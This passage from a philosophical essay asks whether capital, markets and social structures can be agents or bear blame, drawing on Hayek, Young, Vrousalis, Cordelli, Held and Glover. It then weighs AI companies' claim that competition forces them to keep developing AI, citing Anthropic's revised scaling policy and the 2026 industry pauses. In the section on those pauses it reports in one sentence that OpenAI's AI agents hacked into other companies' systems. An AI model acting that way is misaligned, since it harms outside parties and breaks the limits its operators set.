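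Capital as a whole is in one respect a better candidate for agency than the bond market. Resources tend to pass to whoever makes money grow, so the tendency towards growth can persist even if many owners stop wanting it. This looks more like a goal of the whole than anything the ten funds had. But natural selection also passes resources to whatever increases fastest, so we should compare the two before accepting that capital has a goal.

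Natural selection produces eyes and wings, and biologists learn a lot by asking what an organ is for. Dennett wrote about the reasons of "Mother Nature". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*, Hayek thought it a fallacy to infer a designer from order in nature, and he was frustrated that people made the same inference about order in society. Languages, for example, have grammar, although nobody invented the process by which they evolve.

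Natural selection fails the condition on representations, however purposeful its products look, because nothing in the process represents where it is heading. Its mistakes are evidence of this. The nerve from a giraffe's brain to its voice box runs down the neck, loops round an artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres. The corresponding route was short in the fish from which giraffes descend, and the nerve stretched as necks grew longer. An engineer with a drawing of the animal would have moved the nerve, but selection only favours whichever variant leaves more offspring under present conditions. It can therefore lead a species into a way of life that the next change of climate will end.

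Capital differs in one respect, because the firms through which it grows do look ahead. A mining company may spend money for ten years before it sells any ore. But that foresight belongs to the company, which uses it to pursue its own profit, possibly at the expense of other companies. The economy as a whole does not act on any comparable forecast. Where people have wanted someone to look after the whole economy, they have had to set up a separate organisation, such as a central bank.

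These organisations can make mistakes in the way agents do. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and gave little attention to the housing market, where the instabilities behind the 2008 crisis were building up. A central bank that aims for stability but has an incomplete picture of the economy is an agent making a mistake. The economy itself had no picture to correct except its prices, which leave out any cost that nobody has to pay. Farrell and colleagues point out that prices may not reflect the harm from carbon emissions at all until a state intervenes, for example with a tax.

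Capital as a whole is therefore closer to natural selection than to the robot. It is a process of selection among agents, some of them very powerful, and it has a direction, but nothing in it represents a goal for the whole process. This conclusion applies to economies as they work now. If one organisation came to own most of the world's firms and ran them on a common plan, it might pass the test, but the agent would then be a very large company rather than capital as a whole.

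### From growth to agency, and from agency to blame

People who describe capital as something that expands by itself, and then condemn it, usually infer both that it is an agent and that it can be blamed. The first inference doesn't follow from growth alone. An unpaid debt also grows without anyone making a new decision, yet nobody would say that the debt was pursuing a goal, though the lender and the court that enforces the contract may be.

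The other step is from being an agent to being a moral agent. Pettit's bottle robot is an agent but not a moral agent, and the same is true of a dog or a cat. Even if all the objections to market agency failed and capital turned out to resemble a beehive, a critic who wanted to blame it would still have to show that it could judge its options morally and act on that judgment.

One way to check is to ask what would happen if someone gave capital a reason. In 2014, British customers of the clothing chain Primark found messages sewn into clothes they had bought. Herzog quotes one that read "Forced to work exhausting hours". The messages had apparently come from South-East Asia through many warehouses, in garments whose movements the market had coordinated. Herzog notes that the market passes on information about supply and demand, but not about working conditions unless someone attaches a message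 to the goods.

Suppose the customers act on the message and stop buying the dresses. The shop cuts its orders, and perhaps its prices, and demand at the factory falls. The moral objection is lost along the way, since demand would fall in the same way if the dresses had merely gone out of fashion. Markets are good at coordinating strangers partly because they drop this kind of detail, but this also makes it impossible to put a complaint to the market and get an answer to it. Primark has staff whose job includes replying to complaints, even if the reply might be evasive, whereas nobody can reply on behalf of the global market in clothes.

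The missing information also affects how far we can blame buyers and sellers. Herzog argues that people who know only prices often don't know what they are doing in any morally useful sense, like someone pressing buttons on an unfamiliar machine. She doesn't think this excuses them, because they often have a duty to find out. Markets already rely on much knowledge that prices don't carry, since traders talk to one another, firms build reputations and customers read reviews. Better sources of this kind could convey moral reasons more widely, but still to people rather than to capital itself.

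### Hayek's argument that no one is unjust

If nobody can reason with a market, perhaps nobody can complain about its results either. Hayek drew roughly this conclusion in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, where he held that justice is a standard for conduct. *The Mantle of Justice* explains that, on his account, this standard applies to individuals and firms, which can act towards a given end, but not to the market order, in which people and groups with incompatible goals deal with one another. A shopkeeper who cheats a customer acts unjustly, but nobody wrongs a potter who loses her living because people have switched to plastic plates, even though she may suffer more than the customer. Hayek thought that anyone who says "society" has wronged her is imagining a culprit.

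In a passage that *Hayek on Social Justice* quotes, Hayek grants that the market's distribution of benefits and burdens would in many instances be "very unjust" if someone had deliberately allocated them. He argues that no one did. When market institutions first appeared, nobody intended or foresaw their effect on particular people, so he considers it absurd to demand justice from the process.

Hayek is right that something which isn't an agent cannot act unjustly. But in the same passage he adds that these institutions were "permitted to continue" because people found that they improved the prospects of all or most. Permitting something is an act, and on Hayek's account people did it after looking at the results. If they can keep the rules for that reason, they can also change them when the results are bad. Farrell and colleagues similarly point out that people worked for a long time to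 set up institutions such as deposit insurance and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which restrain some of the harms of finance.

The effects also do not stay unforeseen. A follower of Hayek could answer that legislators can foresee only the general pattern, not which potter will go out of business. That is true, but it is a weaker excuse than it seems. A factory owner who leaves a press unguarded cannot defend himself by saying he didn't know which worker would lose a hand.

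*Is Social Justice a Mirage?* (Haeffele and Storr, 2019) holds that a thorough critique of social justice must deal with rules that predictably favour some groups and disadvantage others. Suppose the banks in a town may lend only to people who own land. Anyone who knows the rule can predict that it will keep tenants' children poor, even if nobody planned this and no loan officer treats any of them unfairly.

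Hayek could accept part of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and the American economist Frank Knight thought that the framework of rules could be just but the resulting incomes could not, because markets reward people for satisfying wants, which has nothing to do with moral merit. The encyclopedia replies that some rules lead to more deserved results than others, so we might prefer those rules, other things being equal. The remaining dispute is whether predictable results are a reason to call a rule unjust.

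In *Free market fairness*, Tomasi suggests that many defenders of free markets already judge them partly by their results. When they predict that markets will help the poor, they imply that a system that failed to do so would be morally defective. One can judge an institution defective without thinking it guilty, just as one can condemn a dangerous staircase without blaming it. That judgment leaves open how to judge the people who knew the staircase was dangerous and left it there.

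### Markets and AI models as social technologies

Farrell and colleagues deny agency to markets for a different reason, and extend the denial to artificial intelligence. They class markets, bureaucracies and democracies as social technologies, which process information so that large numbers of people can coordinate. Each does this by producing "lossy" summaries, which leave out details that nobody can recover from the result. A price sums up countless decisions about a product, and an election result millions of opinions. In their view, large AI models do the same for text and pictures. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers.

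They think we see agents here because large systems are hard to think about otherwise, and because people have always passed on information through stories about invented characters, such as Hercules or Peter Rabbit. They describe a real agent as one that can perceive a changing world and act on it, revise its models of that world as evidence comes in, and devise new goals. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) restates the position, calling it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) places the position within a growing body of work that treats AI as a cultural force rather than a humanlike mind.

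This argument works well for prices, but less well for bureaucracies. A tax office summarises a population in a few categories, as Farrell and colleagues say. But it also has objectives, files and officials who can decide to change a policy, so it meets Pettit's conditions for agency, and he counts states among group agents. A social technology can therefore also be an agent, and we have to look at how it is organised to tell whether it is.

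The same caution applies to AI. A large model stored on a disk may be only a summary of human writing. An AI agent is a program that uses such a model to choose a step towards some goal, observes the result and chooses again. Such a program seems to have at least what the bottle robot has. Farrell and colleagues allow that some AI systems may become more like intelligent agents, though in 2025 they regarded this as hypothetical. Even if they are right about the models themselves, a system can be an agent when one of its parts is not.

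The table below compares the cases, using Pettit's demands on an agent and, in the last column, the further demand on a moral agent.

| | Has a goal | Pursues it across varied circumstances | Has representations that guide it | Can grasp a moral reason and act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can-collecting robot | Yes, from its makers | Yes, within limits | Yes | No |
| Natural selection | No, only a tendency | Adapts organisms, but without foresight | No | No |
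| Bond market | No, only its traders do | Adjusts to many changes, but traders can ruin one another | Prices, but these guide the traders | No |
| Capital as a whole | Only as if | Growth resumes after many shocks, but no plan directs it | No, only its firms and other members do | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has procedures for doing so |

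## Harm done by a structure that nobody directs

If capital is not a moral agent, nobody can sensibly resent it or demand an answer from it. But people can still judge an economic system unjust, as they might a law, and take that as a reason to change it. They can also ask who keeps it going. The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed an influential account of how to do this without looking for a culprit, which she explained through the story of a fictional tenant.

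Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, describes Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer has bought her central-city building to turn into condominiums, so she has to move. Apartments near the mall are few and expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. To widen her search, she spends her savings on a down payment for a car. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom apartment forty-five minutes' drive from work, where she would sleep in the living room. Then she learns that she must deposit three months' rent, which she no longer has, and she faces homelessness.

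Nobody in this story has clearly wronged Sandy. The old landlord was entitled to sell, the new one asks for a typical deposit, and an agent at an apartment-finding service went out of his way to help her. Young still calls her situation an injustice, because it is neither her fault nor bad luck like a lightning strike. Where housing depends on the market and nobody builds non-profit housing on a large scale, some people will predictably end up like Sandy. This is structural injustice, meaning wrongful disadvantage that many people produce by acting within accepted rules.

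Young explains how such a result can happen without anyone intending it. Many people move to the suburbs because they think suburbs are more comfortable than city centres, and the suburbs get better schools and shops. Some city neighbourhoods lose residents and money and become less safe, which seems to confirm what people thought. Planners decided long ago where to put the highways and railways, and their decisions still limit where someone without a car can live.

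Estlund (2020) observes that the idea of structural injustice is useful because it does not depend on individual guilt, and that people resist it for the same reason. Hayek would have resisted it too, but the residents of Sandy's city can foresee the shortage and change some of the rules that cause it.

### Domination by the market or by owners

Some critics of capitalism make the stronger complaint that it dominates people. People are dominated when they are subject to a power they cannot control, even if nobody ever uses it. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could stop being kind at any time. These critics disagree about who or what dominates people in a capitalist economy.

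In an interview with Polychroniou in *Dismantling Domination*, William Clare Roberts, who wrote *Marx's Inferno*, said that earlier radicals had thought of the capitalist as a monopolist and the government as his enforcer. On Roberts's reading, Marx saw that capitalists depend on the market just as workers do, and that a capitalist who acted differently would lose his place to more effective rivals. Everyone's livelihood depends on the decisions of many other people, which nobody can predict or control, a condition Roberts calls impersonal domination.

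This view leaves nobody to blame for the power of the market as a whole, since even the people who gain most from it are subject to it. But it doesn't excuse everything an employer does. Roberts says that the market transforms other kinds of domination rather than replacing them, and gives the example of a boss who can fire a worker at will. A boss who uses that power to bully someone, when he could easily avoid it, is to blame for the bullying. *Impersonal Domination in Marx's Capital* similarly distinguishes the capitalist class's domination of workers from the market's domination of society as a whole.

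Vrousalis, in *The Capitalist Cage*, denies that a structure can dominate anyone. He argues that people who say it can are confusing the dominator with what gives the dominator power. He imagines a man who finds a woman in a pit and could easily pull her out, but demands an extortionate price. The man dominates her, but he would have done the same to another man. If someone else is pushing women, and only women, into pits, the man's power over her is part of a pattern, and Vrousalis calls the domination structural. Structural domination involves a dominator, a dominated person, and a regulator, which is any agent, role or norm that upholds the relation between them. On his account, capitalists dominate workers under capitalism, and the main regulator is the state, which enforces property and contracts.

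Vrousalis's account therefore requires dominators, but they don't have to act together. He imagines a prison with 990 prisoners and 10 guards, where a few prisoners squeeze out through gaps in the cells and become guards. The proportion of guards always stays at about 1%, although nobody planned it. An alternative without a prison is possible, but the guards would be worse off under it, so each has an interest in not letting too many prisoners through. They have power over the prisoners as a group without needing a common plan, and a guard can enforce discipline while expecting the others to neglect it. Vrousalis thinks capitalists have power over workers in the same way. If he is right, a class can hold power without being an agent.

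In a shorter piece on the same argument, Vrousalis writes that people can hold an unjust power without being blameworthy for holding it. His example is Jean Renoir's film *The Grand Illusion*, about French prisoners of war and their German guards, who are decent people caught up in a war. He thinks blaming individuals or groups cannot account for all the wrong in such a case. He considers the regulator a better candidate for blame, since he is willing to accept that the state is a collective agent. But he leaves open whether someone who helps to uphold a dominating relationship must be at fault to count as a regulator.

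The political theorist Chiara Cordelli questions whether owners have the power that Vrousalis attributes to them. Vrousalis has argued that owners always dominate, whatever their dispositions, as even a benevolent slave master does. In *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, Cordelli argues that owning a factory is not enough to control anyone's labour, because the factory also has to stay in business, which depends on what investors expect it to earn.

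Suppose a mill will earn 10 a year indefinitely. If investors can get 5% elsewhere, they will value the mill at 200, because 5% of 200 is 10. If interest rates rise to 20%, they will value it at only 50. If the land and machines would sell for 80, the owner now does better to close the mill and sell them, although neither the machines nor the workers have changed. Cordelli's historical example is the American rust belt in the early 1980s, where the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates sharply and many factories then closed, leaving their owners with no workers there to dominate.

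This is a good objection to the claim that owners always dominate, but a weaker one to the claim that they usually do. While the mill is running, its owner can dismiss people, and that power is real even though it depends on investors' confidence. Cordelli also argues that employers do not dominate even then, because a job offer only adds to the options a worker already had. She accepts that an employer may exploit a worker who has no decent alternative, and that he can be seriously blameworthy for it. On her view, we can still blame an owner for what he does to his workers, but not simply for being an owner.

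Cordelli argues that investors are not the real rulers, because they are not a collective agent. They have no procedure for reaching shared judgments, they compete, and imitating one another does not amount to coordinating. Many workers are also investors through their pensions. She calls the result the "rule of none" rather than domination, because there is no will behind it and everyone is subject to it. She objects to it because it is alienating. She imagines a trustworthy computer that makes someone's most important decisions, such as which career to pursue, in ways that the person could reasonably endorse. The person would still be unable to see the resulting life as her own. Cordelli thinks citizens are in a similar position when private investment determines their society's future.

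No investor is to blame for that overall pattern. Cordelli allows that a state might dominate its citizens if it could replace this way of investing and didn't, though she doubts that every state could. Whether such a state would be at fault depends on whether the alternative is better. Her alternative is a central planning agency and public banks, and she ranks freedom from alienation above efficiency. Someone who cares more about having a job than about helping to plan the economy might reasonably disagree.

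The dispute about who dominates may matter less for blame than it seems. *Up Close and Personal*, a conference paper, defends the ordinary view that the boss dominates the workers, and rejects the reply that the market leaves him no choice. A boss who had no choice about wages could still choose whether to harass his staff. He also usually has an acceptable alternative, which is to take lower profits, whereas a highwayman's victim must hand over his money or die.

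But *Up Close and Personal* also denies that identifying the dominators tells us whom to condemn. In nineteenth-century Britain, marriage law gave a husband extensive power over his wife. A husband who refused to use that power and campaigned for reform still dominated his wife, since the law let him change his mind. A bachelor who defended the law had no wife to dominate, yet he seems to deserve more condemnation than the husband. If so, we should judge people more by what they do to keep or change a structure than by their position in it.

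### Responsibility without blame

Young's model is also about what people do to maintain or change a structure, but she tries to separate responsibility from blame. She contrasts it with what she calls the liability model, under which we look back at a harm and ask who caused it voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. Once we find the culprit, we usually absolve everyone else. She includes strict liability in this model, even though it doesn't require fault, because it has the same purpose. Young thinks we need the liability model. If a landlord lets a building fall apart, or a bank refuses to lend in certain neighbourhoods, people should blame them and the law should punish them.

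However, the liability model does not explain the general shortage. Affluent professionals who want to live in the city centre encourage investors to pay for conversions like the one that displaced Sandy, but nobody can trace her eviction to a particular purchase. If a board votes seven to two to pollute a river, we can count the votes, but there is no such record for the housing market. Most people in that market pursue ordinary aims by accepted means.

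For such cases Young proposes political responsibility, which she later developed into her social connection model. People who contribute to an unjust process share a responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. They meet it by acting with others, for example by campaigning for a new housing policy, and have considerable discretion over how. Sandy shares this responsibility. It would be insulting to blame her for her own eviction, but Young thinks people in her position should often take the lead, because they have the most at stake and understand things that officials may miss.

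Nobody can work on every injustice they are connected to, so Young suggests considerations for deciding where to act. In 2003 she listed connection, power, privilege and interest. According to Risse's (2011) review, her last book, *Responsibility for Justice*, drops connection and adds collective ability. A zoning board has power over the housing shortage because it can permit apartments near the mall. A wealthy condominium buyer may have little power but is privileged, so she can adapt to change without serious hardship. Sandy has the strongest interest in reform. A tenants' association would have collective ability because it already has members who can act together.

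Young notes that those with the most power over a structure often have the most to gain from keeping it, so she says that people with less power must put pressure on them. Her model does not identify which reforms would work. Risse makes this point about her discussion of American welfare policy. He thinks that someone could accept what she says about social structures and still know very little about which programmes would get people out of poverty.

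### When neglect becomes a fault

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected that responsibility cannot look only to the future. Suppose a member of the zoning board learns that the city is short of apartments and that the board could help by permitting more of them. On Young's account, she now has a responsibility to act but is not to blame for the shortage. If she has still done nothing ten years later, then on Nussbaum's view she is at fault for failing to act. Otherwise people could neglect their responsibilities indefinitely without ever being guilty of anything.

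Young had a partial answer. According to Risse, she accepted that others may criticise people who do too little or whose efforts are useless, so she could say that the board member deserves criticism but not blame. That distinction is hard to maintain if blame includes demanding an answer from someone at fault for a wrong. Residents who ask the board member why she ignored them for ten years are demanding such an answer, even if they don't want anyone to punish her.

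Young also had a practical reason for avoiding blame. She thought that people who feel accused become defensive and try to blame someone else, which divides those who need to work together. That is often true, and a housing campaign may do better to invite the board member to a meeting than to denounce her. But this is a reason to be careful about when to express blame, and it doesn't show that the board member is innocent.

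A better reply appeals to the discretion Young gives people. The board member may have spent those ten years improving the water supply, and nobody can do everything. This would be a good defence if true, but it would not help someone who had done nothing about any injustice in that time, just as a rich man who may choose which charities to support cannot use that freedom to justify never giving. Many cases will fall in between, and in those it is hard to say whether someone has done enough.

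Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, defends Young's model but acknowledges that blame seems not to fit a harm with no identifiable perpetrator, and that it is intolerable for nobody to answer for such a harm. Nussbaum's objection suggests a way to reduce this difficulty by separating the original harm from the later neglect. The board member did not make Sandy homeless and should not be blamed for that, but she knew about the shortage, could have proposed a remedy and chose not to. Her neglect has an identifiable perpetrator, so Young's own liability model can apply to it.

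This works well for someone who already has an official position. Most people connected to the shortage can do little about it alone, and they can say that nobody had organised them. Virginia Held, another American philosopher, argued in 1970 that being unorganised is not always an excuse. She imagined strangers on a subway train who watch one passenger attack another when they could easily stop him together. Held thought such a group could be morally responsible for failing to act, even though it was only a random collection of people, because it was obvious what they should do.

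Held extended her argument to a case where the right action is less obvious. Passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building and can free him only by working together, but it is unclear how. They may not be at fault for failing to carry out a particular plan, since they had no way of agreeing on one. Held argued that they could still be at fault for failing to form a group that could choose one.

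If only agents can be blamed, blaming a crowd most plausibly means blaming the people in it, each of whom could have suggested a plan, listened to someone else's or offered to help. Someone who called for volunteers and got no answer would have done her part. On this reading, Held's argument doesn't depend on a collective mind, and it can apply to people who are not yet a group agent.

In the first version of Vrousalis's prison story, each guard can say that he could not have abolished the prison alone. In the second, guards and prisoners together elect a warden to improve life for everyone, and the prison continues as before. Vrousalis uses this to show that an organised government can exist without anyone intending to preserve the prison. But the warden's job includes considering alternatives. If she knows that everyone could live without the prison and never raises the matter, she is at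 fault for that, even though she did not design the prison. Voters who know about the alternative and never ask her about it share some of the fault.

Home buyers are harder to organise than a few people in a street because they mostly don't know one another, they disagree about remedies, and each has little influence. An ordinary buyer who has never tried to organise the others is therefore hardly to blame. Developers and banks have less of an excuse if they already belong to trade associations, and a city government has even less of one because it is already organised and can change the zoning rules.

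The Staffordshire potters who petitioned for a limit on children's working hours did what Held's argument requires. Suppose another pottery owner faced the same competition but refused to sign because he couldn't be bothered. That competition would have been an excuse for not cutting children's hours in his own works, but not for refusing to sign.

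## When AI companies say that competition leaves them no choice

Companies that train the most capable AI models can offer a version of the potters' excuse. They can say that if they stopped, a less careful rival would go on, so stopping would change nothing and they are not to blame for continuing. This uses the system account as an excuse, and it may sometimes be a good one. But it depends on claims about rivals that outsiders can't easily check. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading companies, paused some of their work, which is evidence about how much choice they had.

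### If I don't do it, someone else will

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main case is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover notes that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same. Few people would take the argument seriously from them, yet he thinks it is very hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. People who judge acts in other ways can't simply ignore it either. MacAskill (2014), writing about career choice, argues that every moral theory should count making a difference as one important consideration.

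Glover separates acts that make no difference from acts that make a very small one. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits have scruples, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry, although no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of the total, however many people he spreads it across. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

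The speed of AI development is also a matter of degree. If five companies each bring the same dangerous capability forward by a month, each may think its own month too short to matter, but together they take away five months that everyone else could have used to prepare. The principle is less useful when the outcome is all or nothing. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model on the same day, one company's refusal prevents nothing directly.

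Glover doesn't think it helps to give the common retort, "What if every company reasoned like this?" The company can reply that it will continue only while its rivals do. Once that condition is included, imagining everyone acting the same way gives the same answer as looking at one company's choice. If the condition is left out, following the test can be a terrible choice. For example, a state that disarmed alone during a nuclear stand-off might not survive.

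Glover thinks it more promising to look at side effects. A scientist who refuses a job in weapons research can look for more useful work, may slightly lower the field's standing among his colleagues, and can campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. Glover accepts that these effects may not be enough to justify refusing if the scientist is obscure, has a large family and can find no other job, so he might be right to take it. The effects would matter much more if he were as famous as Bertrand Russell. A leading AI company is closer to Russell's position, because competitors and governments watch what it does.

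The companies' argument is stronger than the scientist's in one way, since they say that whoever replaced them would be worse. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to be first to build a dangerous system. The chance of disaster is 10% if the careful one is first and 20% if the careless one is, so it is 15% overall. If the careful company drops out, the chance rises to 20%. But competition may make both companies hurry. If hurrying raises both risks by half, to 15% and 30%, the overall chance is 22.5%, and it would be safer for the careful company to drop out and let its rival slow down. Staying and dropping out are equally dangerous if hurrying raises the risks by a third.

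Nobody knows the real figures, and one company's departure would slow its rivals less when there are many of them. Still, a company can't justify staying in the race just by showing that it is more careful than its competitors, since each of them may also believe that it is the careful one.

### Justification and duress

"A worse company would take our place" and "we had no choice" are different defenses. J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956) distinguishes justifications from excuses. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was wrong, while someone who excuses it admits that it was not good but pleads, for instance, that others forced him to do it. A company that says it makes the world safer by staying in the race is justifying its conduct, and if it is right, it has nothing to excuse. A company that says its rivals forced it to stay is conceding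 that it would have been better to stop. A company may fall back on the excuse if the justification fails, but it can't take credit for choosing to stay in the public interest while also claiming that it had no choice.

The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Complicity and Causality* (2007), describes a case in which the justification would succeed. Kidnappers tell him that unless he tortures one innocent person to death, they will do the same to a hundred. He thinks he would be justified in obeying if they mean it and he has no other way to save the hundred. An AI company has weaker grounds, because it is guessing what its rivals would do and usually has other ways to influence them. Gardner adds that if he refused, the kidnappers would still be at fault for the hundred deaths. Likewise, if a careful company left the race, a careless one would still be to blame for its own carelessness.

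Gardner also argues that someone can be an accomplice to a wrong only if they make some causal difference to it, and that accomplices make this difference through the main wrongdoer's actions. This partly supports a company that says its departure would change nothing. But if its presence makes a careless rival skip safety tests to keep up, the company has made a difference through that rival, and it can't defend itself by saying that its own tests were thorough.

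Duress is the excuse of someone who does wrong under a threat. In English criminal law, roughly, the threat must be of death or serious injury, the defendant must have had no reasonable way to avoid it, and a person of ordinary firmness might have given in too. A defendant who chose to join a violent gang usually cannot rely on threats from the gang that he should have foreseen. The courts do not accept duress as a defence to murder.

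Moral excuses need not follow the law, but by these conditions an AI company is far from the standard case. If it stopped, it might lose customers, researchers and investors, and might eventually close. That would be a serious loss, but most of the people who run it would be left with less money and influence. They also entered the business knowing that they would have rivals. If the threat is instead that a rival's system will harm everyone, the plea is again a justification and depends on risks like those in the example.

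Even where duress applies, its effect is limited. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* criticises this defence of arms sales. It accepts that we may sympathise with people forced to do something terrible, but holds that duress softens our judgment of them without making the act right.

Being easy to replace might lessen responsibility even without a threat. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) proposes a model of how people judge responsibility, which predicts that they will hold someone more responsible the harder he would have been to replace. They would therefore assign fairly little responsibility to Steinbeck's easily replaced tractor driver, and more to each company that can train a leading AI model, because there are few of them. The model describes how people judge, and they may judge badly, but the reasoning fits Glover's, because someone who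 is hard to replace makes more difference by refusing.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Many people thought that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause training in certain circumstances, whatever its rivals did. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for models that reached a given level of dangerous capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that commitment.

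In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy but did not mention the pause. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, since tests could not show whether a model was safe or dangerous. Governments had been slow to act. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, called the highest standard of protection against model theft "currently not possible". The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

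The last reason is a good excuse for not having the strictest safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should train a model that needs them. Anthropic can decide on its own not to build a model that the best-equipped intelligence services would want to steal, even though no company can defend its computers against those services alone. To get from "we cannot make this safe alone" to "we may go on", Anthropic must also argue that stopping would achieve too little or sacrifice too much.

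What the announcement says about costs is some evidence against the claim that competition leaves Anthropic no choice. Anthropic says it introduced the previous level of safeguards, including filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, "unilaterally and at reasonable costs". So it had room to act alone at that level, though it warns that this may not be true of higher ones. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own. If its example led them to do so, then one company's actions can change its rivals' behavior, which is the kind of side effect Glover had in mind.

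Whether Anthropic broke a promise is less clear. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity says the policy always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving a stronger impression. A commenter on the post says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. If they did, competition is a poor excuse for the misunderstanding, because it may explain why a company can't keep a promise but doesn't require the company to overstate how firm the promise is.

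### The pauses of 2026

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July, after OpenAI's AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. He later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. This is the description of the AI race most favourable to the companies, because such a dilemma can trap people who would all prefer to slow down. But it does not fit a company that wants to win and would refuse to slow down even if its rivals agreed to. One can test whether it fits a company by offering that company a rule that binds everyone equally.

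On 28 July, in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writes that the tools would be for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

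Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that by August the frontier of AI development seemed "sort of paused". He compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He noted that the comparison is imperfect because the AI companies had made no formal agreement.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day. If this continued, Glover would call it a spiral, like a run on a currency, where each person who stops buying lowers confidence and discourages the next. A race can speed up in the same way, and perhaps slow down too,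 if each company that holds back makes it safer for the next to do so. But endorsing a slower pace is much easier than keeping to one. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether the companies were pausing for safety or making a strategic retreat.

Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after another security failure, and said that this set it back against its competitors. On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay that no incident had prompted. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before a model that advances the frontier can be used in research to improve later models.

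The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic refute the claim that competition leaves an AI company no room at all to stop. Anthropic was not short of money. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it had raised $81.3 billion in a share offering on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the delay.

The obvious reply is that short pauses do a company little harm, so they are weak evidence that it could take a long one. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. A six-week delay uses up about half its lead, but a six-month delay leaves it three months behind, perhaps with fewer customers and researchers. The pauses were also partial. Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects at Anthropic were continuing, which would make up for some of the lost time. OpenAI also had reason to stop and repair its security, regardless of what it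 thought about the industry's pace.

This reply is sound, but it replaces "we can't stop" with a claim about how long a company can stop and what it would lose, which the company can estimate and outsiders can question. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January. We would learn more about its slack from a longer delay than from the first six weeks.

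### A duty to seek common rules

If competition is all that stops a company from slowing down, it has a strong reason to want a rule that slows its rivals too. A company in that position, like the potters who petitioned Parliament, also has a duty to help organise others. The companies now say they want such rules. In their essay of 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for common standards so that companies that take longer to test and secure their systems do not lose out to faster ones. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. His proposals would require companies to assess a model's risks before training it as well as before selling it, and would let a regulator ban the release of models that are too dangerous.

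Large companies may also hope that costly rules will hold back smaller competitors, as Wedgwood may have. Their proposals therefore deserve close examination, but a rule can serve a company's interests and still be needed. How a company responds to a particular bill that would burden it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. A company that lobbies against a limit on everyone can't use competition as an excuse, and neither could the mill owners who fought the Factory Act.

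A national law might not be enough, since a company could still point to competitors abroad. That is presumably one reason the employees asked for an international effort, which would need some way to check who was training what. Until such an effort exists, competition may lessen a company's blame for moving faster than it thinks wise, provided that the company has used what room it has to slow down and really continues because it fears a worse rival.

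Before any law passes, a company can also state publicly how long it would pause if named rivals did the same, and what proof it would accept that they had paused. It loses very little if the rivals refuse, and if they accept, it can no longer say that they are forcing it to continue.

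## Whether an AI system can be blamed in its own right

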